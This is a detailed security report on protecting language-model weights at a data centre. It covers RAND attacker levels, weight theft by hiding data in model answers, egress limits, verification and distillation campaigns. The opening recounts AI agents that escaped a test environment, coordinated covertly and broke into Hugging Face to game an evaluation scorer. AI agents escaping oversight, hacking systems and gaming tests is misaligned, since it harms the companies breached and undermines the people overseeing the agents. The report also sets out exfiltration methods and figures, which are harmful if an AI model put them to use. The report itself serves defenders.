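The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they were most active from July 11 to 13. They entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, then gained control of a machine and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its published software was clean.

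OpenAI later gave more detail in a technical report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a user's account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider.

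METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated through an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that OpenAI had intended to keep these agents isolated from one another. She had expected a few separate escapes, or one agent that had created several helpers.

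*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that investigators concluded the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automated scorer worked. According to the investigators, the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and wanted to make the scorer accept them. A list of attackers sorted by ordinary motives such as money, espionage or revenge would not have included this one. The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but they looked only at July 7 to 13 and relied on data from OpenAI.

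Hugging Face detected the break-in without knowing who was behind it. Its monitoring system used a language model to sort security alerts, and several signals together revealed the attack. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

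OpenAI was much slower to understand what had happened. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. After that alert, staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents, and it found evidence of their role the next day. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the incident on July 21 and later said that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the incident.

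### Do RAND's levels still fit?

In RAND's definitions, staff, expertise, time and money increase together. The attack on Hugging Face didn't fit that pattern, because it involved more agents than the 100 people in OC4's definition, but its main phase lasted a few days, as in OC1's. An agent isn't equivalent to a trained professional, so neither the number of agents nor the duration gives a reliable rating.

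The incident doesn't show that a hobbyist could do the same for $1,000. The attack depended mostly on the unreleased model, and OpenAI let some agents use far more computation than its customers can buy. Bowley's calculation also suggests that, in April, using compute as a substitute for skill was still expensive. Falling prices and better open models could change that even if the attackers stay the same.

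The definitions of OC4 and OC5 include legal cover, intercepted communications, human spies and access built up over decades. Compute and a capable model give a criminal none of these, so the upper levels remain distinct. The boundaries between OC1, OC2 and OC3 are less likely to hold for attacks carried out entirely through software, where one person might soon match a team of ten.

The definitions can cover this, because RAND rates an operation by whether it is "comparable to" a certain group of people. An attack that matches ten experienced professionals is an OC3 operation even if one person with a rented model carries it out. Defenders can no longer assume that a lone attacker belongs to OC1 or OC2. The 2026 study left the definitions unchanged, but that doesn't settle the matter, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their expert workshop in May 2025, before any of these results.

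At the example hub, the team could raise credential thieves to OC3 for software attacks and leave them at OC1 or OC2 for bribery and physical entry. The team should date the rating and revisit it more than once a year. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year. The next models AISI tested exceeded the trend.

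The team also needs an entry for agents that attack without instructions. A tenant could rent one of the 50 servers for a legitimate test, lose control of its agents and not find out until the operator calls. Checking the tenant's identity and intentions beforehand would not prevent this, so the operator has to watch what the rented machines do.

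## Theft of model weights from inside the data centre

To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to get onto a machine at the site, reach the weights in readable form and move them out before anyone stops the transfer. Stopping the attacker at any of these stages prevents the theft. To run a stolen model, the thief also needs enough computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. According to RAND, a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

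### From a foothold to readable weights

RAND groups 38 attack methods into nine categories. The list covers only methods that help an attacker obtain the weights, so it leaves out attacks such as corrupting training data. The last column illustrates how the categories apply to the example hub.

| Category and number of methods | Methods | Where they apply at the example hub |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Using flaws that have a fix, reported flaws without a full fix, single flaws unknown to the maker ("zero-days"), or a large stock of zero-days | Gateway, inference servers, schedulers |
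| Compromising credentials (4) | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, using exposed credentials, widening access already gained | Administrators' and support accounts |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication, deliberate backdoors, faulty code, stolen secrets that a protocol depends on | Login systems and key stores |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong settings, less secure copies, less secure ways to log in | Backups, test machines, management controllers |
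| AI-specific methods (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software, tampered components, prompts that trigger code, model extraction, distillation | Inference servers and the public API |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaching disconnected networks, side channels, wiretaps | Cables and switches, rented servers |
| Physical access (7) | Touching the machines, planting devices, reaching devices elsewhere, evading entry controls, defeating hardware protection, armed break-in, military takeover | Server halls, spare-parts stores, staff laptops |
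| Supply chain (3) | Purchased services and equipment, outside code, vendors who hold information | Firmware, open-source serving software, repair contractors |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organisation, access that the organisation has approved | Staff of the operator and the model owner |

RAND warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company may defend its main systems well and still lose the model through a forgotten copy. Attackers also combine methods. At the example hub, an attacker might use an exposed password to get into a support account, then use a wrong permission to reach the scheduler, which can start programs on any model server.

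Ordinary encryption doesn't protect model weights during inference, so each of the example hub's 200 model servers holds a complete readable copy in memory unless the operator uses confidential computing. A thief who controls one server can take the whole model. Suppose, for illustration, that each server had an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Real servers aren't independent, because they all run the same software, and a flaw that gives an attacker access to one probably gives access to the rest.

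Flaws in the inference software and stolen administrator credentials deserve attention first at a serving site, since either can give an attacker control of many model servers at once. Less secure copies of the weights come next, because they let a thief avoid the well-guarded machines. Insiders are just as important, as they may already have access that an outsider would need several methods to get. A military takeover would also work, but an operator can do little about it beyond choosing where to build.

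RAND advises owners to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. A serving site can do this with stored files but not with running copies, though it can still reduce the number of people and programs that can copy the weights. For example, a technician who restarts a model server doesn't need permission to read its memory. RAND's SL3 calls for software that lets authorised staff work with the weights without being able to copy them easily. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the number of people with access has to fall to the low tens.

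### How long the transfer takes

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights can leave a data centre only physically or through its internet connection. Without a cap on outgoing data, someone could copy the example hub's 1 TB model over a 100 gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, before anyone could respond to an alarm.

The thief has a harder task if the operator inspects outgoing traffic and lets only ordinary answers through. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this case. Their thief already controls an inference server and opens customer accounts. The server then hides pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to those accounts, a technique called steganography. The number of days needed is

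*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where:

- *M* is the size of the model in bits before compression.
- *c* is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, so 1/32 means that the file shrinks 32-fold.
- *E* is the number of bits that the service sends to one user in a day.
- *N* is the number of accounts that the thief uses each day.
- *s* is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data.

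If the defender has the same probability *p* of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days has a (1 − *p*)ᵀ chance of success. Brown and colleagues count a theft as a failure if the defender detects it before the last piece has left, because they consider part of a model far less valuable than all of it.

The inputs are meant to resemble an attack on GPT-4. The model has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, the average user receives ten pages of text a day, the thief runs 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of the output carries hidden data. The formula gives 6,000 days to steal the full model and 188 days if it is reduced to 1/32 of its size. At an assumed detection rate of 0.1% a day, this reduction raises the chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%.

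The example hub sends about 242 gigabytes (GB) of text a day at normal load. If the thief could hide data in 1% of that, they could steal about 2.4 GB a day. The table shows the results for the full model and two compressed versions, assuming a 1% chance of detection each day. All the figures are illustrative.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Uncapped 100 Gbit/s link | Hidden in 1% of normal text | Chance of staying unseen in the text |
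|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (as stored) | 1 TB | 80 seconds | 413 days | About 2% |
| 2 | 250 GB | 20 seconds | 103 days | About 35% |
| 1 | 125 GB | 10 seconds | 52 days | About 59% |

The 1% share is a high estimate. It could mean, for example, that the thief's accounts receive a tenth of all answers and that a tenth of that text carries hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control at most 0.2% of users without attracting attention. If those users received an average amount of text and a tenth of it still carried hidden data, the hidden share at the example hub would fall to 0.02%, and the theft would take about seven years even at one bit per parameter.

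The thief also has to pay for the accounts, unless they can falsify the bills. A tenth of the hub's output is about 6 billion tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 52 days would cost about $3.1 million, more than the $1 million budget in RAND's definition of OC3. The full 413 days would cost $25 million, and the owner might have replaced the model by then.

However, if the same model runs at all three of the operator's sites and the thief has a server in each, the thief needs to take only a third of the file from each site. This shortens the theft from 52 days to about 17, and a team that monitors each site separately will see nothing unusual.

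Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps *p*, the daily chance of detection, fixed however much the thief sends. This assumption affects which speed is safest for the thief. When *p* is small, the chance of going undetected for *T* days, (1 − *p*)ᵀ, is close to *e*^(−*pT*). If sending twice as much each day doubles *p*, it also halves *T*, so *pT* stays the same and the thief gains nothing by changing speed. An alarm that goes off above a certain daily volume favours a slow thief instead. Compression helps the thief at any speed because it reduces the total amount to send.

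*p* is hard to estimate for a real hub. Inference servers do one predictable job, which makes strange behaviour easier to notice, but Brown and colleagues also point out that the servers' load varies enough to hide some of it. A useful estimate counts only the alarms that would lead someone to cut the connection, since an alarm has no effect unless somebody acts on it. For example, an alert at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in didn't stop the evaluation.

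### How far the weights can shrink

Model owners often compress weights to make inference cheaper, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief can accept a slow and expensive recovery once the file is outside the data centre, and Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this allows the file to be. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest entries in a shared table, then corrected the remaining error in further rounds. To recover the model, they rebuilt the weights and trained the model briefly to repair the damage.

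They measured the results partly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25:

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after recovery | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

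After repair training, Qwen2-1.5B compressed to 1.15 bits scored better than guessing, while AQLM, a leading method for running compressed models, did not at the same size. Randomly chosen weights given the same training still scored no better than guessing, so the recovered ability came from the compressed weights. The repair training used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data.

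The exam score does not reflect all of the damage, though. The model's average prediction error on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, which means it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. At 2.03 bits per parameter, the error was only 3.33, so two bits is a safer estimate for a nearly undamaged copy of this model.

Qwen2-7B lost much more at 1.52 bits. Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model, so the experiment can't show whether the model's size or the shorter repair caused the loss. At 3.01 bits, their method did no better than AQLM.

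The suggestion that large models might shrink by a factor of 160 rests on results from Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues could compress its weights to 0.1 bits per parameter and restore them with a very small average error, but they lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the restored Llama models. A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee a working model, because most weights are small numbers. Replacing them all with zeros would also give a small average squared error but would make the model useless.

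These factors also assume that the weights start at 16 bits per parameter. The example hub's owner already stores them at 8 bits, so compressing them to one bit would make them eight times smaller. It is unknown whether a model with a trillion parameters would still work after this, because the experiments that tested working models used at most 7 billion parameters.

An owner can train a model to be harder to compress by making its weights less alike. Brown and colleagues tried this on a similar small model and made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. At the example hub, the same gain would extend the 52 days to between 53 and 57.

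### Limiting what can leave

An egress limit caps how much data a group of machines can send out in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt made an early detailed case for protecting weights this way in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). A frontier model is far larger than emails or source code, which are small enough to be sent out unnoticed. If the servers can't physically send the weights in the time available, the thief fails even with complete control of the servers.

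Greenblatt expected a company's best model to generate, over its whole life, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain. He thought the number of generated tokens might even be similar to the number of parameters. The example hub is a much less favourable case. Its trillion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens in less than 17 days, and its total text output reaches the size of the weights in about four days.

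The limit also has to allow for busy periods. At full capacity, the hub sends 4 megabytes of text a second, so a thief who took over the whole allowance could move the full 1 TB model in 2.9 days, or the one-bit version in less than 9 hours, but customers would notice at once that their answers had stopped. A more careful thief could use only the gap between the normal load and the limit, which is about 104 GB a day. The full model would then take almost ten days and the one-bit version little more than one day, without delaying any customers. The hub therefore also needs to inspect traffic, so that the spare capacity carries only answers.

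Compressing the answers would allow a lower limit. In Greenblatt's design, a weaker model that the owner could accept losing runs on both sides of the boundary. The inner machines encode each answer using the weaker model's predictions, so a predictable word takes almost no space. The outer machines use the same predictions to restore the text. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was possible in an optimistic case, compared with 32 bits for a four-byte token in plain text.

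Later experiments achieved less compression. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size with a general model and to 9% with versions adapted to particular subjects. The 9% result is roughly 3 bits per token, assuming four bytes of text per token. With a limit at full capacity, the example hub could use this method to increase the time needed to steal the full model from 2.9 days to 32 days, and the one-bit version from 9 hours to 4 days.

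Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also had the model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, which reduced mathematics and coding answers to about 3% of their original size. The customer then receives different text, which may not be acceptable. In their most extreme method, a small model outside the boundary answers the customer's question, sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt and then revises it, so only ten bits have to leave the boundary. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The researchers don't consider the method ready for production.

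Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He wrote that he wasn't a security expert. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. RAND included hardware-enforced limits in SL4.

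In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 measures with Claude Opus 4, including what its *activating asl3 protections* calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". The controls can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It gave no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long they would delay a theft. The company reported that introducing the controls had forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems.

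Where the limit sits matters as much as its size. The example hub's 50 rented servers may legitimately send terabytes of data to their tenants, so a limit at the edge of the site would have to be high. A thief could copy the weights from a model server to a rented one and send them out as a tenant's data. The operator should put the limit around the 200 model servers and the stored copies, and apply it to all traffic leaving them, including traffic to other machines in the building.

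### Checking that answers come from the model

Even a low limit on outgoing data leaves room for data hidden in genuine-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM inference to detect model weight exfiltration*, propose checking whether the model would have produced the text. A trusted machine runs the same prompt with the same settings and source of randomness, then compares its tokens with those the server sent. A server that chooses different words to carry hidden data will fail the comparison.

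Accelerators can round numbers slightly differently and occasionally produce a different token, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches. A thief can hide a little data among them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report cutting the data a thief can hide to about 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false alarm rate of about 0.01%.

For a model with 200,000 possible tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. At 0.5% of this maximum, a thief who controlled every answer from the example hub could move about 0.67 GB a day. Moving the full model would take about 1,500 days, and moving the one-bit version would take about 188. A thief who received only a tenth of the answers would need ten times as long.

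Even a low false-alarm rate, if it applied to each token, would give the hub 70 false alarms a second at normal load, so staff would have to look for patterns across many answers. The checker also needs computing power and its own copy of the weights, which the operator must also protect. It has to run on machines that the thief doesn't control, and it must check exactly what leaves the building. It doesn't detect data hidden in the timing of messages or in logs that the hub sends to an outside monitoring company.

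Greenblatt suggested paraphrasing answers to destroy any data hidden in them. The paraphrasing would also have to run on a machine the thief cannot access, and customers who need exact code or figures would probably object.

### Marking and rearranging the weights

A forensic watermark can show where a stolen copy of a model came from, though it doesn't prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to selected weights in one layer to encode 128 bits of information, such as the time and the server. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. If the example hub gave each of its 200 model servers a different mark, investigators could tell which server a stolen copy came from.

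The watermark's message could still be decoded without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That test was mild compared with the researchers' own theft scenario, in which the thief compresses the weights severely and then trains on 50 million to 1 billion tokens. They did not test the watermark against that compression or against deliberate attempts to remove it. The owner must also obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark. It may therefore help against a thief who publishes the model, but it offers little protection against a state that runs the model in secret.

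Another idea is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues examine a version that Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. Part of each attention layer, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, depends on two tables of weights called *W*_Q and *W*_K. Only their combined product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K affects the result. The defender picks an invertible matrix *O* and replaces the tables with

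*W*_Q′ = *O*⁻ᵀ*W*_Q and *W*_K′ = *O W*_K.

When the model multiplies the new tables, *O*⁻¹ and *O* cancel out, so the product is unchanged. The defender can choose a new *O* every few minutes.

The weakness is that the thief can use the unchanged product as a common reference for aligning pieces stolen at different times. Brown and colleagues easily recovered a single layer this way. Relearning the whole model at once proved much harder, so the defence may still hinder the thief, but they conclude it isn't sufficient alone. They also tried adding noise, which increased the thief's reconstruction error by nearly 50% and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%. A skilled attacker could filter out such simple noise.

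*CloakLM*, published in June 2026, rearranges the weights in accelerator memory to make them harder to reconstruct from a raw memory capture. Serving software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and a predictable order, so someone who captures the memory from outside that software can work out which numbers belong together. *CloakLM* shuffles the layers during loading, scatters the blocks across memory and fills spare capacity on the connection to the accelerator with meaningless traffic.

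Its developers could rebuild up to 11 GB of an unprotected model from captured memory in about eight hours. With the blocks scattered, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time. The extra traffic also slowed the capture of 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. Shuffling didn't measurably slow the generation of answers as long as it was infrequent. Their test of eavesdropping on the connection was weaker, since they simulated the equipment and used a small classifier instead of a language model.

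*CloakLM* relies on trustworthy server software. An attacker who controls that software, as in Brown and colleagues' scenario, can look up where each block went. The method is therefore most useful to a model owner who trusts the serving software but not the surrounding hardware or neighbouring machines.

### Where the time estimates fail

The long delays at the example hub depend on its sending only text. Images, sound and video carry far more data, and a thief can hide more in them. Using Brown and colleagues' inputs for an average user, the formula gives these times for their model:

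| What the average user receives each day | Full model | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column represents half a bit per parameter, at which even Qwen2-1.5B lost some of its ability. The differences between the rows matter more than the exact times. If one in a thousand requests at the example hub returned a 1.5 MB image, this would add about 220 GB a day and nearly double the outgoing data. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from those that produce images or voice. The operator can then keep a low limit on data leaving the language model's servers and allow more from the others.

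Someone inside the data centre can carry model weights out without using the network. Weights are so large that sending them out hidden in text is slow, but a terabyte fits on a memory card. In Greenblatt's design, the data centre has a single entrance, everyone who leaves is searched, and maintenance staff work in groups whose members watch one another. An ordinary hub can't easily work that way, because technicians regularly replace failed parts. Its operator can encrypt the disks, keep the keys elsewhere and destroy failed disks on site. These measures protect stored files but not the weights in a running server's memory.

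Insiders can also change the controls that the formula assumes are fixed. An administrator who can raise the egress limit, add an exception for a new destination or silence an alarm may cut the time needed for a theft from 52 days to a few seconds. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to weights, and a hub should apply the same rule to changes in its limits. Two-person approval is weaker when both people report to the same dishonest manager or when an attacker has stolen both accounts. Anthropic directed its 2025 measures at non-state attackers. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, put sophisticated or state-controlled insiders outside the scope of that security standard.

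Backups need separate treatment because they routinely send large files. If the example hub copies 1 TB of weights to another site every night, a thief can redirect or repeat the transfer without hiding the weights in answers to customers. The operator can give backups a separate connection with fixed destinations and encrypt the files before they enter it. The receiving site must protect the weights as well as the hub does.

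Greenblatt notes that an attacker inside the data centre could use the model there, without the owner's monitoring, instead of copying the weights out. This access ends when the operator removes the attacker, so it is usually less harmful than stealing a permanent copy. An egress limit does not prevent it, because the attacker receives only ordinary quantities of text.

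## Copying a model by querying it

An egress limit doesn't stop a customer from copying a model through its answers, because the hub sells those answers. The customer can do this in two ways, neither of which requires a break-in. Parameter extraction uses the answers to calculate some of the model's weights. Distillation uses them as training data for another model, which learns to answer similarly but has different weights.

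### Calculating weights from answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used ordinary customer access to recover one layer of weights from commercial language models, though not in its exact original form. They targeted the last layer. By the time a prompt *p* reaches that layer, the model has reduced it to a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*p*). The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

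scores = *W* × *g*(*p*)

*W* is a table of weights with one row per token and *h* columns, where *h* is the width of the model. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. LLaMA 65B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 8,192. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions, whatever the prompts. Someone who collects more than *h* complete lists of scores will find that each new list is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives *h*, and the same data gives *W* multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

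Commercial APIs did not return scores for every token, but some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which was enough to reconstruct the rest. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They recovered only the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $200, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000.

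The researchers warned the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The design fault was giving every customer both detailed scores and a way to adjust them. A hub can withhold these features from customers who don't need them.

The method doesn't extend to the whole model, because it depends on seeing the direct result of a single multiplication. Earlier layers are more complicated, and their results can't be observed directly because later layers transform them. Carlini and colleagues explain that older methods for reconstructing entire networks rely on tiny changes to the input, which are impractical when the input is made of tokens. Those methods also can't handle components such as attention and had worked only on networks orders of magnitude smaller. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4%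 of the total.

### The campaigns of 2026

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers, which doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distill those models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

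The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | Secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved answers |
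| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Forwarded requests from users of certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning and grade answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company collected fastest. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax of using a shell company to set up a reseller that would collect conversations.

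Several companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, because it shows a student model how to reach the answer. OpenAI guards its models' reasoning for the same reason. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers in an internal test recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts, but in only 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) says Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

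### Replies and outside evidence

The companies have said little in public. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters when Anthropic repeated its accusations in October, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports.

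Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists GPT, Gemini and Grok models as targets alongside Claude. But the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records, and some details are puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions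 of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

Reuters found independent evidence by reviewing over 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the documents describe researchers collecting answers from American models and companies building software to automate the work. They support the claim that distillation is widespread in China, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts or its descriptions of fake accounts.

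### What a hub can see

A hub can look for accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or timing. It can also check the volume of use and the prompts themselves, since a copying campaign may send tens of thousands of variations on one request. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.

Request volume is better at revealing some campaigns than others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through its network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which looks like a person asking a few questions.

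Resellers make the other signals less useful. They open accounts under false identities, often with stolen cards or keys, and sell access to people the model's owner doesn't serve. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Legitimate gateways can have a similar effect if they remove details about their users, because the hub then receives one large stream of requests from many people. When a developer buys old conversations, only the original customers are visible to the hub. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks.

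Khilar tested what a hub could learn from the prompts alone if every other way of linking accounts had failed. Khilar's monitor summarises the topics each account asks about, compares them with recent traffic, and looks for groups of accounts that differ from that traffic in the same direction. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million real chatbot messages, added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, and then tested the finished system on 17 later weeks of data.

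It caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none. When the simulated attackers padded their accounts with ordinary prompts, the best version still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

However, the attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the attackers' share was 2.5% or less. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. A campaign that grew slowly also made the monitor treat its traffic as normal.

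Relayed requests from real people, like those Moonshot forwarded, may be impossible to tell from ordinary requests by their content. Khilar gives a limit on detecting any campaign that behaves exactly like some group of honest users. If such a group appears in a given week with probability *π*, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction *α* of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign with probability at most *α*/*π*. For example, if the honest group appears one week in five and false alarms are limited to 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks.

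Prompts are more useful once the hub has found part of a campaign by other means. Given 30% of the attacking accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of them, although this test assumed that the hub knew the campaign's size and could set ideal thresholds. This result supports tracing a network before banning individual accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

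At the example hub, the operator holds the payment and network records, but the model's owner has more to lose from distillation. The contract between them should state who looks for distillation campaigns, which records they share and how long they keep customers' prompts.

### What false alarms cost

Honest customers also send large numbers of similar prompts, for example to test a model before buying it. When Khilar simulated honest groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, an early version of the monitor flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged distillation. A professional evaluation team could therefore lose its account.

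Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted to between a tenth and a hundredth of the earlier amount, with a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

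A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests would block about 147,000 a day on the example hub, which handles about 147 million at normal load. If a campaign sent 30,000 requests a day, as Moonshot's did, and the filter caught every one, about five in six blocked requests would still come from honest customers. If the campaign sent 3 million a day, that share would fall to about one in 20, so an error rate that is acceptable during a huge campaign may be too high the rest of the time.

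CNN Chile reports that since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where its false positive rate is under 0.1%, so honest customers can pay for requests blocked by mistake.

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. This is riskier than refusing, because customers the hub wrongly suspects would receive worse answers without knowing it. The hub would also break its promise to supply the model they paid for.

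A provider can change its API to defend against copying without judging customers' motives. Claude's API returns reasoning in encrypted blocks, which a developer's program sends back with the next message. Distillers found that they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by changing the surrounding conversation, because the API accepted blocks outside the conversation that produced them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

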